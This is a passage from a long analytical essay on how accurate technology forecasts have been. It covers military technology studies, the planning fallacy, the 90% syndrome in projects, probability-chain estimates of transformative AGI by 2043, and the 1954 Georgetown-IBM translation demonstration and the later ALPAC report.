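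### Military technology and the readiness scale

The highest success rate comes from Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, at least four for each, and the average accuracy was 76 percent.

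To decide what counted as success, they used technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA devised and the US military adopted:

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Worked out a possible use |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the key idea can work |
| 4 | Made the parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made the parts work in realistic conditions |
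| 6 | Tested a prototype in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype where people will use it |
| 8 | Finished the actual system and passed its tests |
| 9 | Used the system successfully on real missions |

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology had reached level 8 in any country by 2020, or if somebody was selling or using it, even experimentally. Armies often leave a new weapon unused until there is a war, and Kott and Perconti wanted to score forecasts about technology separately from forecasts about politics, so they did not require level 9.

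This is a sensible choice for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it leaves out most of the errors in milestone forecasts. A system at level 8 may cost too much, be too hard to make in quantity, or not fit with anything else an army owns. Even level 9 doesn't indicate price. The Space Shuttle had reached level 9 by the mid-1980s, when NASA was still promising 24 flights a year and flying at most nine.

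Several other decisions affected the score:

- The authors removed the forecasters' caveats. They turned "possible, if there is enough progress" into a flat statement that the technology would exist, which made the forecasts harder to get right.
- The judges could give partial credit. If we count only the forecasts that scored above one half, 59 of the 81 were right, or 73 percent.
- The list contains some opposites. One forecaster expected that no aircraft would carry laser weapons and two others expected that one would. Whatever happens, someone is right.
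- The judges did their work by 2018, so a few forecasts still had up to two years to come true.

Kott and Perconti also found, using a third and more generous measure, that 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89 percent, pointed to areas where researchers had made significant advances and were still working. This measure is far too easy to pass. A forecast of fusion power would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s, because people keep funding research on unsolved problems.

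Forecasts about gathering and handling information did much better than forecasts about weapons, armor and vehicles, with average scores of 87 percent and 65 percent. Albright found a similar advantage for computing, and Fye and colleagues found one for both computing and robots. The advantage therefore appears in three separate samples, which is unusual for a finding in this field. Nobody has a tested explanation. Steady trends in computer chips probably helped, but some of the military forecasts about information were also very easy, such as one from 1999 that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield.

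### Why the success rates are not comparable

It is tempting to line up these results and ask which forecasters were best:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Judges agreed it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | Happened within 30 percent of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
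| Mullins | 423 long-range forecasts | Same rule | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A finished, tested system existed somewhere | 76% |

But the same forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that someone in 1996 expected a technology in 2020. The 30 percent rule allows an error of about seven years in either direction:

| Technology arrives | Scored by deadline | Scored by the 30 percent rule |
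|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Right | Wrong |
| 2018 | Right | Right |
| 2026 | Wrong | Right |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong |

Scoring forecasts by whether they came true by their deadline counts overly cautious forecasts as correct. This limits what the scores can show about whether forecasters lean towards optimism or caution, because they can detect only excessive optimism.

Whether a forecast succeeds depends at least as much on the event it predicts as on the date. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. The first forecast is close to what Kott and Perconti scored, while the second is about ordinary use. If half of the technologies that reach level 8 on time also reach ordinary use on time, a success rate of 76 percent at level 8 becomes 38 percent for ordinary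 use. The choice of end point could therefore explain the whole gap between the best and the middling results in the table, even if the forecasters were equally skilled.

Only one of the long-range efforts that Kott and Perconti review, a project called TechCast, seems to have scored adoption directly. Its experts forecast the year in which 30 percent of potential users in industrialized countries would have adopted a technology. For forecasts about ten years ahead, the project reported average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other. It appears to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent, so this record may be less impressive than it looks.

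Some forecasts are also much easier than others, and few studies measure the difference. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 predictions about mental health care over 30 years, of which 13 (72 percent) were right, close to their own result of 76 percent for military forecasts. But half of the 18 predictions were that something would not happen, and a person tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. Without a similar comparison for the military forecasts, 76 percent could be excellent or ordinary.

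Who scores the forecasts also matters. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues were about 67 percent accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent for himself. He contrasts these scores with the under 50 percent that outside judges gave Kahn and Wiener. People who score their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps them interpret vague wording but also helps them find a meaning that came true.

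Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) looked for large studies of this kind and found that they all had many of the same limitations. The rates are still useful within each study, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast, so computing's advantage over other fields is more believable than any of the overall percentages.

### Whether errors ran early or late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how long an event would take to happen as often as they underestimated it. Mullins reached the same conclusion for long-range forecasts. This is surprising given the histories of fusion and driverless cars, where nearly everything came later than forecast.

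Both results need a large qualification, because nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens. Mullins had dates for only 236 of her 423 forecasts. For most of the other 187, the event still had not happened when she checked, many years after it was due.

If half of the 236 dated events (118) came late, and we also count the 187 as late, then 305 of the 423 forecasts, or 72 percent, were too optimistic. This is an upper estimate, because some of the 187 can't usefully be called late. For example, a forecast that the economy would grow at a certain rate until 2000 is wrong rather than late if it didn't. Still, the finding that errors were balanced applies only to things that eventually happened.

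The same figures show that long-range forecasters were fairly good at predicting when events would happen but much worse at predicting whether they would happen at all. Of the 236 events that happened, 152, or about 64 percent, fell within the allowed period. The most common mistake was forecasting an event that has not happened to date, which accounted for 187 failed forecasts, compared with 84 that failed because the event came at the wrong time.

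Some forecasts were also too cautious. In the 1964 RAND report, only 19 of the experts' 58 forecasts were for events that did happen, and the dates they gave for those events were on average about six years too late. The same panel was too pessimistic about some technologies and much too hopeful about others, and an average would have hidden both errors.

All of these studies probably miss the cases where forecasters were most overcautious, because they start from lists of things people expected and so contain almost nothing about inventions nobody foresaw. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any difficulty in judging the forecasts, since an army can be hurt as badly by a weapon it failed to foresee as by one it expected that never arrived.

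### Forecasts of human-level AI

Unfinished cases are a bigger problem for forecasts about artificial intelligence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, but they could score only those whose dates had passed, so they looked at the pattern of the predicted dates. Experts disagreed widely with each other, and as a group their predictions were much like both those of non-experts and the older predictions that had already failed.

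This is a reason to doubt that expertise helped, but it doesn't show how wrong the open predictions are, since two groups can give the same dates and both be right. Most of the predictions also covered only when the machine would arrive, not how long it would then take to become cheap or reliable.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, consider most earlier attempts to forecast AI ineffective and suggest that vague targets may be the reason. Their main exception is a 1995 textbook that extended the trend in computers' chess ratings and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997. The forecast could use an agreed rating system, which general intelligence lacks. Its success fits the larger samples, in which forecasts based on numerical trends did better, but one famous case, whether a success or a failure, is weak evidence.

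Finished cases are still scarce. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted under researchers' direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Projects followed from a promising start

A different approach is to take projects that have all reached some early stage and track what happens to them. This is closer to the question about milestones, because every project has already had its first success.

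The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared weapons programs that had mature technologies when they began developing a product with programs that did not. GAO considers a technology mature at level 7 on the readiness scale, when a prototype has worked in the conditions where soldiers would use it. The programs that started with immature technologies went considerably further over budget and took longer than planned.

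Readiness at the start therefore seems to help predict later trouble, but it is less clear that waiting would have helped. Ambitious programs are more likely to need immature technologies, and they are also more likely to run late because they are large and complicated. Maturing a technology first also takes time. If a laboratory spends four years bringing a radar from level 5 to level 7 before the program officially begins, the program may finish on schedule, but the soldiers will still have waited those four years. A measure of delay that starts at the official beginning leaves them out.

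In medicine, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues selected papers from leading basic science journals that claimed clear promise for treating or preventing a disease, and checked what had come of each finding about two decades later. Most findings had not led to a licensed treatment, and very few treatments had come into wide use.

This is some of the best evidence for Bar-Hillel's point about the distance between a first step and the last, because the researchers chose the findings for their promise rather than their outcome. But a claim of promise in a journal is a weak milestone. Scientists have good reasons to mention possible treatments, and a journal can publish the claim long before anyone tests the idea on a patient. Projects that have passed a harder test, such as a large trial in patients, should do better. Some of the findings may also have contributed indirectly to other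 treatments, which a search for treatments based directly on them would miss.

Robert Gross and colleagues found that the energy technologies they studied usually took decades to go from invention to wide use. That time includes the years before any convincing demonstration as well as the years after it. They chose only technologies that did come into wide use, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often technologies succeed.

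Suppose that 20 technologies pass the same test. Eight come into ordinary use within ten years, four take longer, and eight never do. Someone who studies only the 12 successes will find that two-thirds of them took ten years or less. But a technology that has just passed the test has only a 40 percent chance of being in use within ten years. Forecasters need this second figure, and they can't calculate it from a history of successful technologies alone.

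### Using a reference class

These samples are useful in practice as a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose outcomes help to judge a new one. The forecaster first finds out how often those cases succeeded and how long they took, then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Forecasters who start from the details of their own plan tend to predict dates that are too early, which is an example of the planning fallacy.

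Choosing the class is the difficult part. Suppose an army official says in 2026 that unmanned supply trucks will be in ordinary use by 2046. The samples offer very different starting points:

| Reference class | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Technology forecasts of more than ten years (Fye and colleagues) | 14% |
| Long-range technology forecasts (Mullins) | 37% |
| Military vehicles and aircraft (Kott and Perconti) | 66% |
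| Military information technology (Kott and Perconti) | 87% |

The official's claim is about ordinary use, but the last two rows count a technology as soon as a tested system exists, which is an easier standard to meet. The 87 percent figure therefore doesn't fit the trucks, even if they are mostly software. The other rows suggest a 14 to 37 percent chance that the trucks will arrive between 2040 and 2052, the period that the 30 percent rule allows. Even that range may be too high, since many of the forecasts in the first two rows were about a first appearance rather than ordinary use.

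The official could then adjust the figure up, because driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and down, because supply trucks have to cross broken ground while an enemy tries to stop them. People can easily use such adjustments to get back to the number they wanted at the beginning, so it helps to write down the reference class and its rate before adjusting.

The rates are less exact than they look. Mullins's 37 percent comes from 47 successes in 128 technology forecasts, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 28 to 45 percent. The true uncertainty must be larger, because the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent and these came from only 12 reports. If one report was wrong about the cost of reaching orbit, for example, many of its forecasts would have failed together.

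None of these classes quite fits a milestone forecast. The scored samples treat each forecast as a separate statement, so they rarely record that a forecaster expected one achievement to solve the remaining problems. The projects that researchers followed forward start from an early success, but there is usually no record of what anyone expected to happen next. We can learn from these samples that promising technologies often fail to arrive, but not how much of the forecast error was slip and how much was lag. Separating the two requires two forecast dates and two actual dates for the same technology. The fusion and rocket programs are among the few that have produced all four dates or are likely to.

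## Why remaining work is underestimated: experiments and models

Large samples can show how often technology forecasts fail, but not how the forecasters arrived at their dates. Psychologists can study this more directly by asking people when they will finish a task and then recording when they do.

### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honors thesis. They asked each student for a best estimate of when they would finish, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each student submitted their thesis.

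| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer.

The students' worst-case estimates were about seven days too short on average, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. About half the students missed their worst-case date, which is stronger evidence of underestimation because hardly anyone should miss a true worst case.

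Part of the gap between the predicted 33.9 days and the actual 55.5 could arise without any bias. Suppose a job takes 30 days three times out of four, and 90 days when something goes wrong. A student who predicts 30 days has correctly named the most likely time, although the average is 45. But that student would finish on time three times out of four, while fewer than a third of the thesis students did.

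The researchers then asked 104 students about projects they intended to finish in the coming week. Academic projects took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students were 74 percent sure of meeting their academic predictions but met only 37 percent of them. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so the students were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

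Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they predicted how long a project would take. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7 percent about earlier projects, and 3 percent about what might go wrong. The predictions were only about a day too short, and students who mentioned the past were not significantly more accurate, so the recordings don't prove that ignoring the past causes the error. A further experiment gives better evidence that it does, because the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their prediction.

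The predictions still contained useful information. Students who predicted longer times for their theses usually took longer (correlation 0.77). A manager could use such estimates to rank jobs by length even if all the dates were too early.

Other researchers have found the same bias many times. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites studies of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

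### How far a thesis resembles an engineering program

Like milestone forecasters, the thesis students were estimating remaining work, because they were close to the end. But they knew a thesis was possible, since many others had finished one, and they had little to gain from misleading an interviewer. An engineer depends on suppliers and regulators, may not know whether a solution exists, and may need an attractive date to win funding.

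Deadlines also affect student projects and technology programs differently. Students with an outside deadline for their academic project expected to need 5.9 days on average. The work was due in 12.9 days, and they finished in 11.0. A deadline can make a student work harder, but Livermore did not achieve ignition by its 2012 deadline.

Buehler and colleagues cite one case closer to engineering programs, a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. The case still differs from developing a new technology, because the equipment had worked before.

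The experiments are good evidence that people underestimate remaining work even when the task is familiar and they have no motive to deceive. But we can't use them to estimate how large the error would be for a fusion plant.

### Listing the parts of a task

If people underestimate a job because they overlook parts of it, listing the parts should lengthen their estimates. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes one of the experiments Kruger and Evans ran to test this in 2004, in which people estimated how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Moher writes in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that this kind of listing both lengthens estimates and reduces the planning fallacy.

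Later results are mixed. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry on a computer. Students whose instructions mentioned quick parts of the job, italics and boldface, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no parts. Students whose instructions mentioned a slow part, typing phonetic symbols, gave longer estimates than those whose instructions mentioned no parts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

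In another of their experiments, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. Those who had read about an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, gave longer estimates than those who had read about the last step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Listing parts that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. None of these students did the task, so the experiments measured how the estimates changed but not whether they became more accurate.

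Huang (2021) found no evidence that breaking down a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy among online workers. Carney (2023) reported that listing a task's parts lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was due to chance. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tested a related remedy and could not reproduce an earlier finding that students make better predictions after listing reasons they might do poorly on an exam.

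A list of obstacles is therefore most likely to help if it includes slow jobs that the forecaster would otherwise have forgotten. Even a long list doesn't guarantee a realistic date, as Dunne's list of issues for the LIFE plant shows.

### Waiting for the last obstacle

Even a forecaster who judges every obstacle correctly can be wrong about the whole project, because ordinary use has to wait for all of them. Suppose five obstacles remain after a milestone, and engineers have an 80 percent chance of solving each one by a certain date. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of solving all five by then is

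0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Each of the five obstacles looks likely to be solved by the date, but the project will probably be late. The engineers would need a nearly 96 percent chance of solving each obstacle to have an 80 percent chance of solving all five.

The same thing happens with durations. Suppose each obstacle takes two years on average, and five teams work on them at the same time. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a team's chance of success in the next month is the same however long it has already been working. With five obstacles left, the next success comes after an average of 2/5 of a year. With four left it comes after 2/4 of a year, and so on:

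average time to solve all five = 2/5 + 2/4 + 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1 ≈ 4.6 years

On average, the teams solve four of the five obstacles in the first 2.6 years, and the last one takes two more years. A manager who counted solved obstacles would report after 2.6 years that the project was 80 percent complete, when only 56 percent of the total time had passed.

Most of the delay comes from uncertainty about how long each obstacle will take. If every obstacle took exactly two years, the last would take two years. If the times were spread evenly between one and three years, the last would take 2.7 years on average. The exponential distribution includes occasional obstacles that take very long, which is more realistic for problems nobody has solved before than for routine construction.

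Both results also assume that the obstacles have nothing to do with each other. In practice, a better computer model or a new material might solve several at once. Suppose that a team can solve its obstacle either through its own work or through a breakthrough that solves all five, and that the two are equally likely to come first. Each obstacle still takes two years on average, and each team still has an 80 percent chance of finishing within about 3.2 years, but the results for the whole project are much better:

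| How the teams solve the obstacles | Chance of solving all five in 3.2 years | Average time to solve all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each team's own work only | 33% | 4.6 years |
| Own work or a shared breakthrough | 58% | 3.3 years |
| A shared breakthrough only | 80% | 2.0 years |

Other shared causes make the outcome more uncertain without changing the average. Suppose funding is equally likely to be generous, so that each obstacle takes one year on average, or tight, so that each takes three. Solving all five obstacles still takes 4.6 years on average, but that is now the average of 2.3 years with generous funding and 6.9 with tight funding. A forecaster who wants to know which figure is more likely to apply should study the budget before the obstacles.

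Solving one problem can also make another harder. For example, adding metal to a rocket booster can make it strong enough to reuse but too heavy to lift its cargo. The chance of solving both problems is then lower than the product of their separate chances.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

So far the forecaster has known what all the obstacles were. Often some of them are mistakes in work that everyone believes is finished.

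Consider a project with 100 tasks whose staff complete 10 a month. The manager expects it to take ten months. But 30 percent of all work is flawed, including repairs, and nobody finds the flaws until later. After nine months the staff have completed 90 tasks, so the manager reports that the project is 90 percent complete and needs one more month. Only 63 of the 90 tasks are sound. The other 27 need repair and 10 have not begun, which leaves 37 tasks to get right:

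time remaining = 37 / (10 × 0.7) ≈ 5.3 months

The project takes about 14.3 months in total. The manager underestimates the remaining work by 4.3 months at the start, and still does after nine months, because nobody has found any flaws yet. Over those nine months, the error grows from 30 percent of the time remaining to 81 percent. A manager's proportional error can therefore be largest when the project looks almost finished.

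Engineers call this pattern the 90% syndrome. Tarek Abdel-Hamid studied it in software projects, and *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes it in several industries. A typical affected project reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. A senior manager told Ford and Sterman that products at his company took 225 percent of the projected time on average.

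Their main example is a chip project they call Rattlesnake. The company planned 34 weeks, with no time to repeat any step. At the original deadline, the work seemed 79 percent complete. Tests of the first prototype then revealed major problems, and after the engineers revised the design, tests of the second prototype revealed more. The engineers finished in week 81.

In the 100-task example, a flaw rate of 30 percent by itself makes the project only 43 percent late. A rate of 50 percent would double the schedule. At the 30 percent rate, the project would take more than 18 months if the staff also had to wait a month for test results after each of the first four rounds of work.

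Ford and Sterman built a more detailed computer model, in which each phase of a project passes its work on to others. Inspectors miss some flaws, and engineers in the next phase build on the faulty work. When someone finds a flaw, the two groups have to agree on a fix, redo the work and inspect it again. These steps take a minimum time even with plenty of staff, so hiring more people may not help much.

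The model also includes a drawback of doing jobs in parallel that the calculation with five teams left out. Engineers who start before an earlier phase has finished have to use preliminary information, and some of their work will be wrong when that information changes. Ford and Sterman also found in their fieldwork that people spend less time checking when they are in a hurry. In their model, more overlap between phases made the 90% syndrome worse. Their companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), adds that engineers sometimes cause further delay by concealing known problems from their managers.

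Colleagues may disagree about how much overlap is possible. Ford and Sterman asked four people on another chip project how much design work could begin before the specifications were complete. The marketing representative and the product architect, who supplied the specifications, thought the designers could start early, but the designer and the design manager thought design work would need most of the specifications first.

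Rattlesnake is only one project, and understaffing or changing customer requirements can also make a project stall near the end. The model is good evidence that undiscovered flaws are enough to produce this pattern, but not that they are its usual cause.

Undiscovered flaws matter especially for milestone forecasts because engineers often can't find them until they reach the milestone. This happened at Los Alamos in 1944 with the first reactor-made plutonium. The list of known problems can therefore grow after a success, and a forecaster who counts only those known beforehand will underestimate the lag.

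### Multiplying the steps to transformative AI

If many things have to go right, a forecaster can estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines "transformative" AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale.

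They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming that the others before it had succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Invent a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Run AGI for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Greatly expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
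| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 10 percent would require unreasonably high estimates for the individual steps.

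Critics usually reply that this method is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that such a chain of steps leaves out other routes to the goal, and that people don't raise their estimates for the later steps enough to account for the earlier ones having succeeded.

Trying a second method helps here, as it did in the bomb project. If two independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent.

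The example with five teams and a possible shared breakthrough illustrates the other half of the reply. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finishing in 3.2 years. But if one team has finished by then, the chance that a second has also finished is 86 percent, because the first success may have come from a breakthrough that helped everyone. By the time four have finished, the chance for the fifth is 97 percent. The correct calculation is

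0.80 × 0.86 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.58

Someone who used 80 percent every time would get 33 percent. Multiplication gives the right answer here if the forecaster uses the right numbers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, but denied having made either mistake. They said they had kept the steps general to avoid excluding other routes, and had adjusted their estimates for a world on its way to AGI. In that world they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also a higher risk of war and regulation. Success at one step can therefore lower the chance of another, which critics of the method tend to overlook.

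The adjustments may have been well intended but too small, and small errors at each step compound quickly. Doubling the odds of every step, which would raise a 60 percent chance to 75 percent and a 90 percent chance to 95 percent, raises the final estimate from 0.4 to 3.3 percent.

Dividing a goal into more steps can also lower the estimated chance of success. If a forecaster gives a step an 80 percent chance, then splits it into four parts and cautiously gives each part 90 percent, the chance falls to 66 percent even though nothing about the technology has changed. Similarly, in the experiments on listing the parts of a task, people's estimates depended partly on which parts the researchers mentioned. But a chain includes only the steps that somebody thought of, so undiscovered obstacles can make its estimate too high.

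### When each side is right

Multiplying probabilities works best for a specific design in which every part has to succeed. A LIFE plant would have needed an efficient laser, cheap capsules, a durable chamber and a supply of tritium, and success with three would not have made up for failure with the fourth. The critics have a stronger case when the goal is broad and engineers can change how they reach it.

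The chip industry's 2001 roadmap expected new light sources and a fall in voltage. Multiplying the chances that the planned light sources would arrive on time would have given a far too pessimistic forecast of how finely manufacturers could print by 2016, because they managed without those sources. The same method would have been a good guide to clock speed, because nothing could replace the expected fall in voltage.

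Transformative AGI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it, falls between these cases. People could reach it by many technical routes, but the definition requires low cost, wide use and the ability to do physical work, so some steps are hard to avoid.

The critics' objection seems strongest for two of the ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 percent chance to a method for machines to learn faster than people do. But a machine that took years to learn a trade would have to learn it only once, because its owners could copy it. They give a 46 percent chance to the expansion of chip and power production, but if AGI became cheap to run because it needed little computation, less of that expansion would be necessary.

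Raising both steps to 80 percent brings the overall estimate to 1.4 percent, which is above the 1 percent in their title but well below the judges' range. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the cost of running AGI. With their 16 percent for that step and their estimates for the five kinds of derailment and delay, the total can't exceed 6 percent even if every other step is certain. To defend a chance of 10 percent or more, a critic therefore has to dispute those estimates, not just object to multiplying probabilities in general.

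## Artificial intelligence, 1954 to 2020: translation, chess and medicine

Many older forecasts about AI can now be checked, unlike forecasts about AI in 2043. One of the earliest followed a demonstration in New York on January 7, 1954, when an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The woman who typed them in knew no Russian. One of the translations was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

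### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

IBM and Georgetown University built the program. It had six rules and a dictionary of about 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, with number codes that the program used to choose between them. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its code made the program check the previous word. If that word was *nauka* ("science"), the code for *nauka* selected "of", and the program printed "science of". Other rules reversed the order of two words or left one out.

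Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he predicted in IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), that electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three.

Dostert and his partners expected to finish the other jobs in the same period. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page *New York Times* story, reported that IBM would design a special translating computer. It would be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars thought they could finish the linguistic work. Dostert told Ubell (1954) that machines able to read printed Russian, which then had to be punched onto cards, were possibly three to five years away.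 On these estimates, all three jobs would be done by January 1959.

Dostert thought that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. One newspaper reported that the rules would cover 20,000 words. That vocabulary is 80 times as large as the demonstration's, but it contains 6,400 times as many possible word pairs. Most pairs cause no trouble, but if even a few in every million needed their own rule, a hundred rules would be far too few. A larger dictionary also has to include more meanings for each word, which brings in many ambiguities that the small one avoided by leaving those meanings out.

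The choice of sentences also made translation easier. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that most came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil." None was a question, a negative or a compound sentence, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. About 20 sentences covered other subjects, and journalists liked these best. The linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for these 20 or so sentences.

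Hutchins calls the demonstration a showcase meant to attract money, but he does not consider it a fraud, because the program did produce the translations. The money came in June 1956, as a National Science Foundation grant that the CIA secretly funded. Georgetown hired more than 20 researchers, who studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

Counting Dostert's forecast from the arrival of the grant would be fair, but it would only move his latest date to the middle of 1961. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it still needed people to correct them.

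### The box in the pen

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. He estimated that the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers by the end of 1958. That autumn he visited almost all the major American groups, and in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) he explained why so many of them had thought that a working system was close. They had solved many problems quickly, but those were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

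Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the same survey, gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. English readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but a computer of 1960 had no information about the sizes of things.

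Many researchers hoped that a program could find the right meaning by checking the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied with another pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." They contain the same words, but "pen" means something different in each.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the computer the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people can infer an unlimited number of facts from the ones they remember. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

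He also described how partial success misleads people. Suppose a program cuts the possible translations of a 20-word sentence from 30,000 to 81. It seems nearly finished because it has ruled out 99.7 percent of them, but four words still have three possible meanings each (3⁴ = 81). Choosing among 30,000 options takes about 15 yes-or-no decisions and choosing among 81 takes about six, so roughly 40 percent of the decisions remain, and they are the hardest. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last 20 percent of a job takes only a quarter as much effort as the first 80 percent.

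He still expected that computers could soon be used for commercial translation if a person corrected the output. He also warned against programs that always print a smooth sentence and are right about 95 percent of the time, because readers may not be able to tell which sentences are wrong.

### The ALPAC report

Three US government agencies that had paid for the research appointed a committee in 1964 to review it. ALPAC (1966), as people call both the committee and its report, found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that nobody was about to. The evidence included a test of how well people understood Russian papers in different translations:

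| Compared with human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers could learn a good deal from the raw machine translations, but found them unpleasant to read. Samples from late 1964 or after include the plant list "wheat, peas, onion/bow, the pine tree". The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and the program printed both because it could not select the right meaning, even in a list of plants. Another program translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

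Correcting machine translations took away most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, compared with $33 for human translators on contract. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts judged its work better.

There was little unmet demand for translation. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the US Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Even a program that worked well would have had to compete with many inexpensive human translators.

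The committee was unfair in places. It pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the output of the newer systems, but the 1954 program had been built for those sentences, while the newer systems had to translate whatever they were given. It considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. Its famous figure of $20 million spent in ten years included equipment and unrelated research, and Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer to what was spent on machine translation in the United States.

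The report ended most American funding for about two decades, although a few projects continued. It recommended simpler aids for translators instead. In a German test with four translators, those using ordinary dictionaries took 66 percent longer on average than those with a computer-made glossary for their text. The sample was tiny, but the result fits Bar-Hillel's view that computers could help translators long before they could replace them.

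### How later systems solved the problem

How late Dostert's forecast was depends on what we count as translation "in important areas":

| End point | Reached | Years after January 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow subject: Canadian weather forecasts | 1977 | About 18 |
| Free, rough translation on the web | 1997 | About 39 |
| Fairly fluent neural translation for the general public | 2016 | About 58 |

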